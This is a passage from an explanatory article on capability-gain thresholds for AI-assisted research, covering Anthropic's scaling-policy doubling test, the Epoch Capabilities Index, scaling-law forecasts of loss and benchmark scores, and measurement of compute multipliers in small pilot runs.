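# Forecasting AI-assisted capability jumps before training versus detecting them afterward

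## What a capability-gain threshold is and when it can be applied

A capability-gain threshold, or gain threshold, is a limit on how far or how fast AI systems may improve before a rule or company policy requires action, such as a published safety analysis, tighter security or a halt to training. It applies to the capability gain, which is the rise in measured ability from one model, or generation of models, to the next. Many other thresholds in AI policy apply to a level of ability, such as whether a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A developer can check a level by testing one model, but checking a gain requires two measurements on the same scale and usually an estimate of how large the gain would have been anyway.

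Interest in capability gains has grown because AI systems now do part of the research that leads to their successors. An AI-suggested change (a change to architecture, data, training method or code that an AI system proposed or found) can improve the next model, which may then find further changes. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives a detailed example of a threshold aimed at this loop in its voluntary safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic worries that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that every other danger the policy lists arrives very quickly.

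### From first experiments to release

Work on a new model begins with research, in which staff, and now AI systems too, test ideas in pilot runs. These are small training runs made to predict the result of a large one. The large model does not exist yet, so any estimate of its capability gain is a forecast. A check at this point comes before the developer has committed most of the computing power.

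The next stage is pretraining, the long run in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The developer can watch the prediction error fall during the run and test a saved copy of the unfinished model. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic planned to track pretraining progress on a weighted mix of data relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, though it called the method an open research question.

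Post-training turns the raw text predictor into a usable assistant or agent, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Gains from this stage are hard to quantify. Anthropic's 2025 rules called for a full round of tests after a 4-fold rise in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as extra computing power. They also called for one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, which the company counted in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

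A developer's staff often start using a model before its release, including for AI research. The start of internal use probably matters more for a gain threshold than release does, since a model that speeds up research can do so as soon as staff begin using it. Anthropic's current policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from automated research or from misalignment, than the models it has already analysed. Outsiders can measure the gain themselves once the model is released.

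### Loss, compute multipliers and effective compute

Developers can predict and track loss, a model's average prediction error on text, more directly than any other quantity. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69.

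Increasing training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, lowers the loss in a fairly regular way. Better methods also lower the loss, and their effect can be expressed as a compute multiplier, the factor by which a change reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. If a new mix of training data lets a developer reach in 500 hours the loss that used to take 1,000 hours on the same machines, the mix has a compute multiplier of 2.

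Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, so it puts hardware and methods on one scale. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as the product of training compute and compute multipliers. If a new model gets 10 times the training compute of its predecessor and benefits from multipliers worth a factor of 3, its effective compute is 30 times as large.

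Anthropic's 2025 definition measures effective compute by performance. A K-fold increase in effective compute is an improvement on the relevant tasks as large as the baseline model would have shown with K times its training compute. This is practical because nobody has to list the separate multipliers, but it requires a reliable curve relating compute to performance to convert scores into quantities of compute.

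### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges benchmarks

Policymakers cannot tell what a model can do from its loss or effective compute, and an individual benchmark is useful only for a short time. Early models fail nearly every question and later ones pass nearly every question, and in either case the score barely moves. A capability index avoids this problem by merging many benchmarks into one score. The best-known public index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI.

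The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) contains the formula for a sister index in mathematics, which Epoch AI rescaled for comparison with ECI. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

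Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce the recorded results.

With a discrimination of 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and a one-unit rise in ability increases that chance to 73%. For a model already three units above the difficulty, the same rise increases the chance only from 95% to 98%. Under the formula, a gain of 23 points on a well-matched test and a gain of 3 points on an easy one therefore count as the same improvement. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share a harder one, the fit can also place all three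 on one scale, even though A and C never took the same test.

That line has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI anchored it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from a little over a year later, at 150. The capability gain between them is 20 points. Calling GPT-5 "15% more capable" would be meaningless because different anchors would give a different percentage, so a gain threshold on such a scale has to use points or points per year.

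Whether an index shows a jump also depends on what it includes. Epoch AI tested four measures for signs of acceleration and found strong evidence in three: ECI, a mathematics index and METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure, built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2 that allows five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This is weak evidence that there was none, because Epoch AI had only about a year of early data for that measure. Still, two honest parties could choose different measures and disagree about whether a jump had happened.

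The last term is the baseline rate, the pace of progress expected without significant AI contributions to research. If an index rose by 15 points a year while people did nearly all the research, the baseline rate is 15 points a year, provided nothing else has changed, though usually something has. On the three measures that sped up, Epoch AI found that the trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was roughly two to three times as steep as the trend for earlier models. It links the faster pace to heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power used when answering. Evidently a new method can double the pace whether people or AI came up with it, so a rule about AI-assisted gains has to consider what caused a speedup as well as how large it was.

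### Anthropic's doubling test

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Anthropic will treat the policy's threshold for automated research and development as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The other condition, which is also enough on its own and is a capability-gain threshold in the full sense, is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, probably because of automation.

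For the dramatic acceleration threshold to apply, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. Automation of research or engineering must be a plausible cause of much of that doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also look likely to steepen further if it continues. Because the cause need only be plausible, Anthropic does not have to prove that automation caused the speed-up before the threshold applies.

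Anthropic uses "double" to mean that one year brings the progress of two baseline years. A footnote gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold in a normal year, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years multiply effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one. The logarithm of the yearly growth factor doubles, from ln 9 (2.20) to ln 81 (4.39). An index that rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute would therefore gain, say, 30 points a year instead of 15.

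The example also shows why doubling progress takes far more than doubling research output. AI researchers do not speed up chip production, at least in the short run. If training compute still grows 3-fold, methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress, at 3-fold a year, in one. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reaches a similar figure of about 2.5 to 3 times the normal growth in compute multipliers. She then estimates how much more labour this would take. Researchers need experiments as well as ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, in a simple model where output varies with the square root of each, tripling output with fixed compute takes nine times the labour. Her range is 4 to 9 times at the start, and perhaps 10 after some months, because the easy discoveries run out sooner. These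 are rough estimates, but it is hard to dispute that a company could double its researchers' productivity and remain well short of the threshold.

Anthropic's Version 3.0, from February 2026, caused this confusion. It described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", and some readers thought this referred to researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant aggregate capabilities and changed the text.

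The baseline in version 3.4 has two parts, and progress must be double both of them. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The other is the fastest progress it has observed over at least three model generations without such contributions. The three-generation minimum keeps one unusually large gain from setting the baseline. Suppose three generations at six-month intervals gain 6, 15 and 6 points. The middle generation alone gained at a rate of 30 points a year, which would put the threshold at 60. All three together gained 27 points in 18 months, or 18 a year, so the threshold is 36. Anthropic sets no minimum for how long the doubled rate must last.

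The historical part of the baseline also settles a case discussed before the July revision, in which progress slows for other reasons, such as late chips, and AI tools make up the loss. Suppose the fastest extended pace on record is 15 points a year, the pace without AI would now be 7, and the actual pace is 15. Progress is then more than twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue at its present pace. It wants to catch the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", which it concedes has "proven difficult to operationalize".

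### The 2025 version and its thousand-fold year

The earlier policy, in force from May 2025, quantified the same idea. Its highest threshold for AI research was the ability to dramatically accelerate "the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic would treat this threshold as reached if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

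A footnote derives the average growth of about 35-fold a year by multiplying three factors. Training compute for frontier models had grown about 4.2-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency had added a factor of 2.8, and post-training improvements a further 3. Two such years make 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to roughly 1,000. The thousand-fold figure appears in the appendix's main text, which refers to an "actual or projected" scale-up and, just before that, to an increase Anthropic had "observed or projected". Projected growth therefore already counted in 2025, and the "expect" in the present policy continues that rule.

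The numerical threshold was uncertain because it depended on a factor of 3 for post-training, which Anthropic labelled an informal estimate. A factor of 2 would lower the yearly figure to about 24 and the threshold to about 550, while a factor of 4 would raise the threshold to about 2,200. The rule also referred to the world's most capable model, which might belong to a competitor whose training compute Anthropic could only guess at. The 2026 wording drops both the fixed number and the fixed period, but outsiders now have more difficulty working out the threshold because the baseline depends on Anthropic's own view of its past and of what would have happened without AI.

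### Observing a doubling and expecting one

A company needs several finished models to observe a doubling. It tests them, places the scores on a common scale, fits a line through the scores and compares the slope with the baseline. For its own curve-fitting, Epoch AI wanted at least four or five data points before it trusted any prediction from a curve. The evidence is solid in that the models exist and others can retest them.

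Applying the threshold still takes a good deal of judgement. Nobody can measure the rate that Anthropic would expect without AI, and the estimated slope depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gave a central estimate of about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when models from other companies were included. If the threshold is 2, that range doesn't settle whether it was crossed.

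Observation is also late. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. If models appear every four months and it takes three of them to establish a steeper trend, the first is eight months old when the trend becomes visible, and the work that produced it is older. Anthropic acknowledged in a stock-market filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened.

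To expect a doubling, a company has to predict how well models it has not yet trained will score. Because the threshold is a rate, it also has to predict when those models will be ready. A 20-point gain that is fast over eight months is ordinary over sixteen. These forecasts draw on pilot runs, scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict loss or scores from model size, data and computing power), plans for new hardware, and estimates of how much the current models are helping. Most of this information is internal to the company. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept out of its public assessment, so readers cannot check them.

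Anthropic's own history gives some reason for caution about such forecasts. Its first policy, in 2023, included a 6-fold scaling buffer, a safety margin between the model under test and the level of concern. The company dropped the figure a year later, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to make such predictions confidently, and it described the forecasts in its 2025 policy as informal. Even so, in November 2026 Anthropic based its determination that it had met the doubling threshold on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

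A forecast can be too high or too low. Suppose a rule allows a gain of up to 30 points a year. If the developer stops a run because the forecast gain is 33 points, but the model would have gained only 27, the result is a false halt. If the forecast is 27 and the developer goes ahead, but the finished model has gained 33, the result is a missed jump. Waiting for the finished model removes most of this uncertainty, but by then the model exists, the computing power has been used, and the developer's staff may already be using the model to build the next one.

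## Forecasting a model's scores from scaling laws

Forecasting a model's scores before it is trained usually takes two steps. The developer first predicts the model's loss from the size of the planned training run, then predicts its task scores from that loss. Developers can now predict loss well, often to within a fraction of a percent. Their predictions of task scores are much less reliable, but forecasting whether a model will cross a gain threshold requires them because such thresholds concern what a model can do.

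### From computing power to loss

The best-known scaling law comes from the AI company DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers then fitted this formula to the final losses:

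$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and it shrinks as *N* grows. The third is the extra loss due to limited training, and it shrinks as *D* grows. The fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because both exponents are small, these two terms shrink slowly. Halving the second takes nearly 8 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much data.

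Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For those numbers, *N* to the power 0.34 is about 4,870 and *D* to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, so the predicted loss is

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{4870} + \frac{410.7}{2520} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

The table compares Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about as much compute, and with a hypothetical run that uses twice as much. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the hypothetical run doubles it by making *N* and *D* each about 1.41 times as large.

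| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Twice Chinchilla's compute | 99 billion | 2.0 trillion | 0.074 | 0.148 | 1.91 |

Gopher was four times as large as Chinchilla but was trained on too little text for its size. Their predicted losses differ by only slightly more than 0.05, yet Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

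Because small differences in loss matter this much, a small percentage error can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Near Chinchilla's position on the curve, a 1% error in the loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of about 1.7, and a 0.2% error is equivalent to misjudging it by about 11%. Rounding the exponents also matters. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), gives DeepMind's exponents to more decimal places (0.3392 and 0.2849). Using those changes the result of the example by 0.02, to 1.92, which is nearly as large as the effect of doubling the compute. The constants are also specific to DeepMind's 2022 data and methods, so today they serve only as an illustration.

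Developers have nevertheless accurately forecast the loss of large runs. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a simpler law, with a floor and a single term in compute, to models that used up to 10,000 times less compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results, and that it was highly accurate. The open research project Marin has published more detail about Delphi, its "ladder" of models that share one recipe and differ in scale. Marin registered its forecast in advance for the largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

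Some forecasters now predict loss over a whole training run. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues at Meta (2026) combined an ordinary scaling law with the observation that loss curves from runs of different sizes have nearly the same shape after rescaling. They used models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training. The method requires the same ratio of training tokens to parameters in every run.

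Results this good depend on the forecaster's skill. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs. A plain fit of DeepMind's formula to 81 smaller runs missed the loss by 0.149 on average, while Marin's own forecast missed by 0.018.

One reason is that the data often don't determine the constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted DeepMind's formula to each of four published sets of training runs in the usual way. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in each set. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of that spread comes from the usual fitting procedure, which often fails to find the best constants. But in an artificial example, two fits that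 were provably within 1% of the best one still differed 75-fold.

These are the extremes of what the data allow, and Marin's result suggests that a careful forecaster can do far better. Still, a forecast can be precise about loss but imprecise about compute. This complicates using a rule stated in effective compute, like Anthropic's in 2025, because it requires estimating compute from loss, which is less certain than estimating loss from compute.

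### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

To turn a loss into a score, forecasters usually fit a curve to the losses and scores of smaller models. The curve is often S-shaped, because a score cannot rise above 100% and rarely stays below what guessing would earn. This works if models with equal losses have equal abilities, which is roughly true. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, accept that models with the same loss tend to perform alike even if they differ in size or number of training tokens. But they found that the relation between loss and scores can change when models are trained on different datasets.

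Task scores are hard to forecast from loss partly because loss is an average over every kind of text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes this objection and adds that no simple family of curves fits all tasks. Suppose 2% of the tokens in a test text involve arithmetic. Lowering the loss on those tokens by 0.5, a large improvement, would lower the average loss by only 0.01, and a slight improvement in spelling and grammar could lower it by the same amount.

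Small models also fail hard tests almost completely. GSM8K is a set of primary-school maths word problems, and the Delphi models score close to zero on it until they reach about 10²² operations of training compute. If three small models score 1%, 1% and 2%, an S-shaped curve through those points might start to climb immediately or only after another thousandfold increase in compute. In an extreme case from *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve put the 32-billion-parameter model close to 100%, but that model scored 12%. Under a gain threshold, a forecast like this would cause a false halt. The same lack of information can also make a forecast much too low, which results in a missed jump.

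Researchers disagree about why some abilities appear abruptly, a pattern often called emergence. One explanation is that the scoring creates the jump. If a ten-step problem earns a point only when every step is right, a model that succeeds at each step half the time solves about 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The underlying skill improves gradually, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. The other explanation is that the trend in some abilities really does change once the loss falls below a certain level. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) treats both as possible, and Lourie and colleagues note that a less strict metric removes some jumps but not others.

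If scoring causes the jump, a forecaster can extrapolate a smoother underlying quantity. With Delphi, Marin forecasts the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which improves steadily even while accuracy is near chance, and then converts that probability into accuracy using a curve fitted to other developers' models. If the ability itself starts improving differently with scale, however, results from small models may give no sign of the change. A jump caused by scoring can still matter for a gain threshold, because capability indices combine ordinary benchmark scores, and a program that is 80% right is of little use to someone who needs a working one.

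Finally, post-training can change a model's scores a great deal without changing its pretraining loss. When the Delphi model with 25 billion parameters was later trained with reinforcement learning on hard competition mathematics, its success rate on those problems rose from about 4% to 29%, according to the model card of *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math*. These figures come from the training problems and might overstate the improvement on new ones. Even so, a forecast based on the pretraining loss would have been the same before and after this training.

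### How often score forecasts succeed

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study to see how many were predictable. They called a task predictable if its scores closely followed a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this definition. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend at all.

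They also found that the trends were fragile. Comparing models trained on different data requires a common text on which to measure loss, and the choice of text could reverse the result. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training collection looked better when they measured loss on web pages, and the other when they measured it on computer code. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three followed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose cleanly as loss fell in one study but did not rise consistently in the other, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in several other details.

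The 39% figure supports only limited conclusions. The models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and a task that all of them fail will appear to have no trend. Lourie and colleagues limit their claim to current practice and expect better techniques to help. The figure also applies only to single tasks. Krajewski and colleagues note that in the same earlier study, the error averaged over many tasks followed a nearly straight line. That is mildly encouraging for forecasts of a capability index, although an average can hide a jump in a single ability that a regulator cares about.

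In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), Stanford researchers offer a remedy for scores near zero. They make a benchmark easier by giving the model part of the answer. One method reveals the beginning of a worked solution, and another reveals the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution influences each token the weaker model produces. The hint level *H* sets the amount of help, and *H* = 0 is the original test.

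With half of the solution's words visible, every Delphi model above 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored over 7% on GSM8K, although without help the scores stayed near zero for another thousandfold increase in compute. More help acted much like more compute. That lets the researchers fit one surface to both:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\big(F,\; L + (A - L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

*C* is the logarithm of training compute (or of model size), and σ is the S-shaped function also used in the Epoch Capabilities Index. *F* is the constant score that weak models get, and *L* and *A* are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. The ratio β₂/β₁ converts between the effects of hints and compute. Small models' results with hints show how steeply scores rise with compute and hints, and setting *H* to zero then gives the forecast for a larger model without hints.

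To test this, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the surface to Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and used the teacher method to forecast the largest model, which was trained with a thousand times as much compute. That model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, and the forecast was within 3 points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low after the researchers added models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

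This is the strongest result so far for forecasting an ability that small models barely have. But the 21-point baseline comes from cases where standard laws are weakest, because the main comparison left out any combination of model family and benchmark in which every model already scored above zero. The large models already existed when the researchers made their forecasts, and only Delphi was a proper ladder of models trained with one recipe. When the teacher method used one training run at each small model size instead of several, its average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs a correct worked solution for every problem, and the researchers expect these to become harder to obtain for benchmarks that still challenge the best models.

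Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, are more optimistic about ordinary forecasts. They skip the loss and predict accuracy *Q* directly from training compute *C*:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose a benchmark has an exponent α of 0.3 and a model scores 37% on it. Under this law, a model with ten times the compute would score about 61%. A tenth of the compute would give 14%, and a hundredth would give 2%. With only two constants, the formula can describe a slow start followed by a steep rise. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first subtract the score a model could get by guessing.

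The researchers trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to the smaller runs, then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct law missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The researchers attribute this difference to errors in the loss forecast, which carry over into the score forecast and grow.

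Lourie and colleagues' pessimism and Krajewski and colleagues' optimism conflict less than they first appear to. Krajewski and colleagues kept the architecture, the data and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed for these tests. They also fitted the law only to scores at least 5 points above chance, which excludes the near-zero results that make forecasting difficult. Their 6.7-fold extrapolation is shorter than the tenfold step in compute that a single new generation might take. These results support short-range forecasts of abilities that the small models already have. A threshold meant to catch surprising gains is more likely to depend on longer extrapolations or on abilities that the small models lack.

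### What post-training can reach

None of these forecasts of pretrained models covers the post-training that released models go through. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what the best post-training achieves with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they drew a "capability boundary", an S-shaped curve placed so that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute score below it.

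They tested whether the boundaries last by fitting each one to the models of one period and checking it against the models of the next. For four of the six, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. These four covered two tests of difficult reasoning, a science exam, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The boundary for instruction-following was less stable, and the one for mathematics changed most. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark rose from 3% at the start of the data in 2022 to 94% at the end in 2026. Better training methods produced that rise, and no curve fitted to the early models would have predicted it.

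The stable boundaries are useful for planning, but they indicate only what a developer with good methods might reach. Most models fall short, so the boundaries don't forecast a particular model's score. Zhang and colleagues also restricted their tests over time to amounts of compute that earlier models had already covered, so the tests show whether a boundary lasts but provide little evidence about larger models. Their results do establish that the size of the surprise depends on the ability. Pretrained models are already close to the boundary on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following, where post-training has much more room to produce a jump.

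### The assumption of an unchanged recipe

All the successful forecasts of a large model from small ones depend on training both in the same way. OpenAI trained its small models with the same methodology as GPT-4, and Marin used one recipe for the whole Delphi ladder. A recipe includes the architecture, the mix of data, the training algorithm and its settings. When the Apple researchers replaced their mix of web text, code and mathematics with web text alone, their law still worked for general knowledge questions, but scores on code and mathematics fell to chance.

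Small details of how models are trained can also change a scaling law. In 2020 an influential scaling law implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and data should grow about equally. They attribute part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the adjustments to the model are at each stage of training. The earlier researchers had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. Partly because of the 2020 law, developers spent about two years building models that were too large for their training data.

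An AI-suggested change is a change to the recipe. Suppose an AI system finds a method with a compute multiplier of 3, and a developer uses it for a run of Chinchilla's size but forecasts the loss from the old curve. The forecast would be 1.94, but the real loss would be about 1.90. That error of about 2% is ten times the error in Marin's forecast, and it is in the dangerous direction because the model is better than expected. A change to post-training could affect scores even more without changing the loss.

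A forecast from the old recipe can still be useful as a reference point. It estimates what the next model would score if the developer only made it bigger. That score is lower than the baseline rate of progress would produce, because human researchers would also have improved the recipe. To forecast the model it plans to train, the developer has to include the recipe change in new pilot runs and refit the curve.

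## Measuring a proposed change in small pilot runs

To estimate the effect of one change, a developer can train a series of small models of increasing size with the old recipe, then train the same series with the change. Comparing the losses gives a compute multiplier at each size, and the trend across sizes suggests how much the change would help in the planned run. Whether this estimate is precise enough for a gain threshold depends on how small an error in loss the developer can rule out.

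### From two ladders to a multiplier

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure at a company that develops open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its model Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them, its "active" parameters, for any one token. The ladder below it ran from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. To test a change, the company does the following:

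1. Train the old recipe at each size, with the same number of tokens per parameter, and fit a curve relating compute to loss.
2. Train the changed recipe at the same sizes.
3. For each changed model, use the old curve to find how much compute the old recipe would need for the same loss.
4. Divide that amount by the compute the changed model actually used.

The curve has the form *L* = *aCᵇ* + *c*, where *c* is the floor that the loss approaches and *b* is negative. Solving it for compute gives the multiplier of a changed model that reached loss *L* with compute *C*:

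$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

To extrapolate, the developer fits a second curve to the changed models and compares the two curves at the planned size.

Reflection AI treats differences under 5% as noise, and it found little useful signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. It also copies the conditions of the large run into the small ones. Beam was trained on its code data 2.3 times over on average, so the company gave the small models little enough data that they repeated it equally often. Otherwise, a small but excellent data source would look better in the pilots than in the large run, where it would be repeated several times.

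Changes can also interact. Two changes with multipliers of 1.2 give 1.44 together if their effects are independent, but perhaps only 1.2 if both fix the same weakness. Reflection AI therefore occasionally bundles many proposals, trains the next-larger model with all of them, and adopts the result as its new baseline if its performance matches the projection. Small changes also matter, because ten independent changes worth 5% each, all barely detectable above the noise, combine to give a multiplier of 1.63.

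Beam's loss matched the prediction from its ladder, which is good evidence for the final recipe's curve but weaker evidence for any multiplier. Checking a multiplier at full size would require training a second full-size model with the old recipe, and a developer has little commercial reason to pay for that.

A multiplier also applies only to a particular amount of compute, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new method as a function of scale. Some gains shrink as models grow, while others increase. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that the gain from enlarging a model partway through training increases with scale. The result of a 7.4-billion-parameter run was slightly below the curve extrapolated from small models, so the pilots gave a good forecast in that case.

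### How an error of 0.024 hides a doubling

Doubling Chinchilla's compute lowers its predicted loss by only about 0.024, and a change with a compute multiplier of 2 would lower it by the same amount. Suppose an AI system proposes a change that does nothing, but the developer uses the pilots to forecast a loss for the planned run that is 0.024 too low. The developer will report a two-fold efficiency gain that doesn't exist, which could cause a false halt. If the change does double efficiency but the forecast is 0.024 too high, the forecast will show no gain, which could lead to a missed jump.

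An error of 0.024 is about 1.3% of Chinchilla's loss. Marin's forecast for its largest model was precise enough to reveal the effect of a doubling easily, but its average error on the largest Delphi runs was three quarters the size of that effect.

Comparing two ladders removes some of this error. If both forecasts are 0.05 too low for the same reason, the multiplier hardly changes. Errors in opposite directions distort it most, and an error of 0.012 in each forecast is enough to produce a false doubling.

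Precise measurements at small sizes can also mislead, because loss falls much faster with added compute there. By DeepMind's formula, doubling the compute of a 268-million-parameter model trained on 32 tokens per parameter lowers its loss by about 0.12, five times as much as for Chinchilla. An error that hardly matters in the pilot runs can therefore exceed the gain at full size.

Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give an example of a small multiplier in *LeRoPE*. They let a model learn 32 numbers that control how it represents the positions of words, which developers normally fix in advance. They trained models at five sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and the changed models had a lower loss at every size. At the largest size, the old method would have needed 3.4% more compute to reach the same loss.

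That figure comes from drawing straight lines between the baseline results, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The researchers also fitted a curve with a floor, as Reflection AI does, but the data barely constrained the floor. Any floor between 0.3 and 1.0 matched the baseline to within 0.006, while the gains they wanted to measure were between 0.003 and 0.010. Depending on the floor, the multiplier for the largest model ranged from 0.98 to 1.12. A value below 1 would mean that the change did harm, which the measured losses rule out. The best-fitting curve gave 3.1%, close to the first estimate, but a developer who reported only that number would hide the uncertainty.

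Repeating runs with different random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of its data, shows how much of a measured difference is due to luck. With three seeds at 217 million parameters, Karypis and colleagues found that the average gain was 3 to 7 times the typical variation between runs, and that the worst model with the change beat the best baseline model. These results show that the change helped at this size, but not how much it would help a model hundreds of times as large.

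### How much tuning small models need

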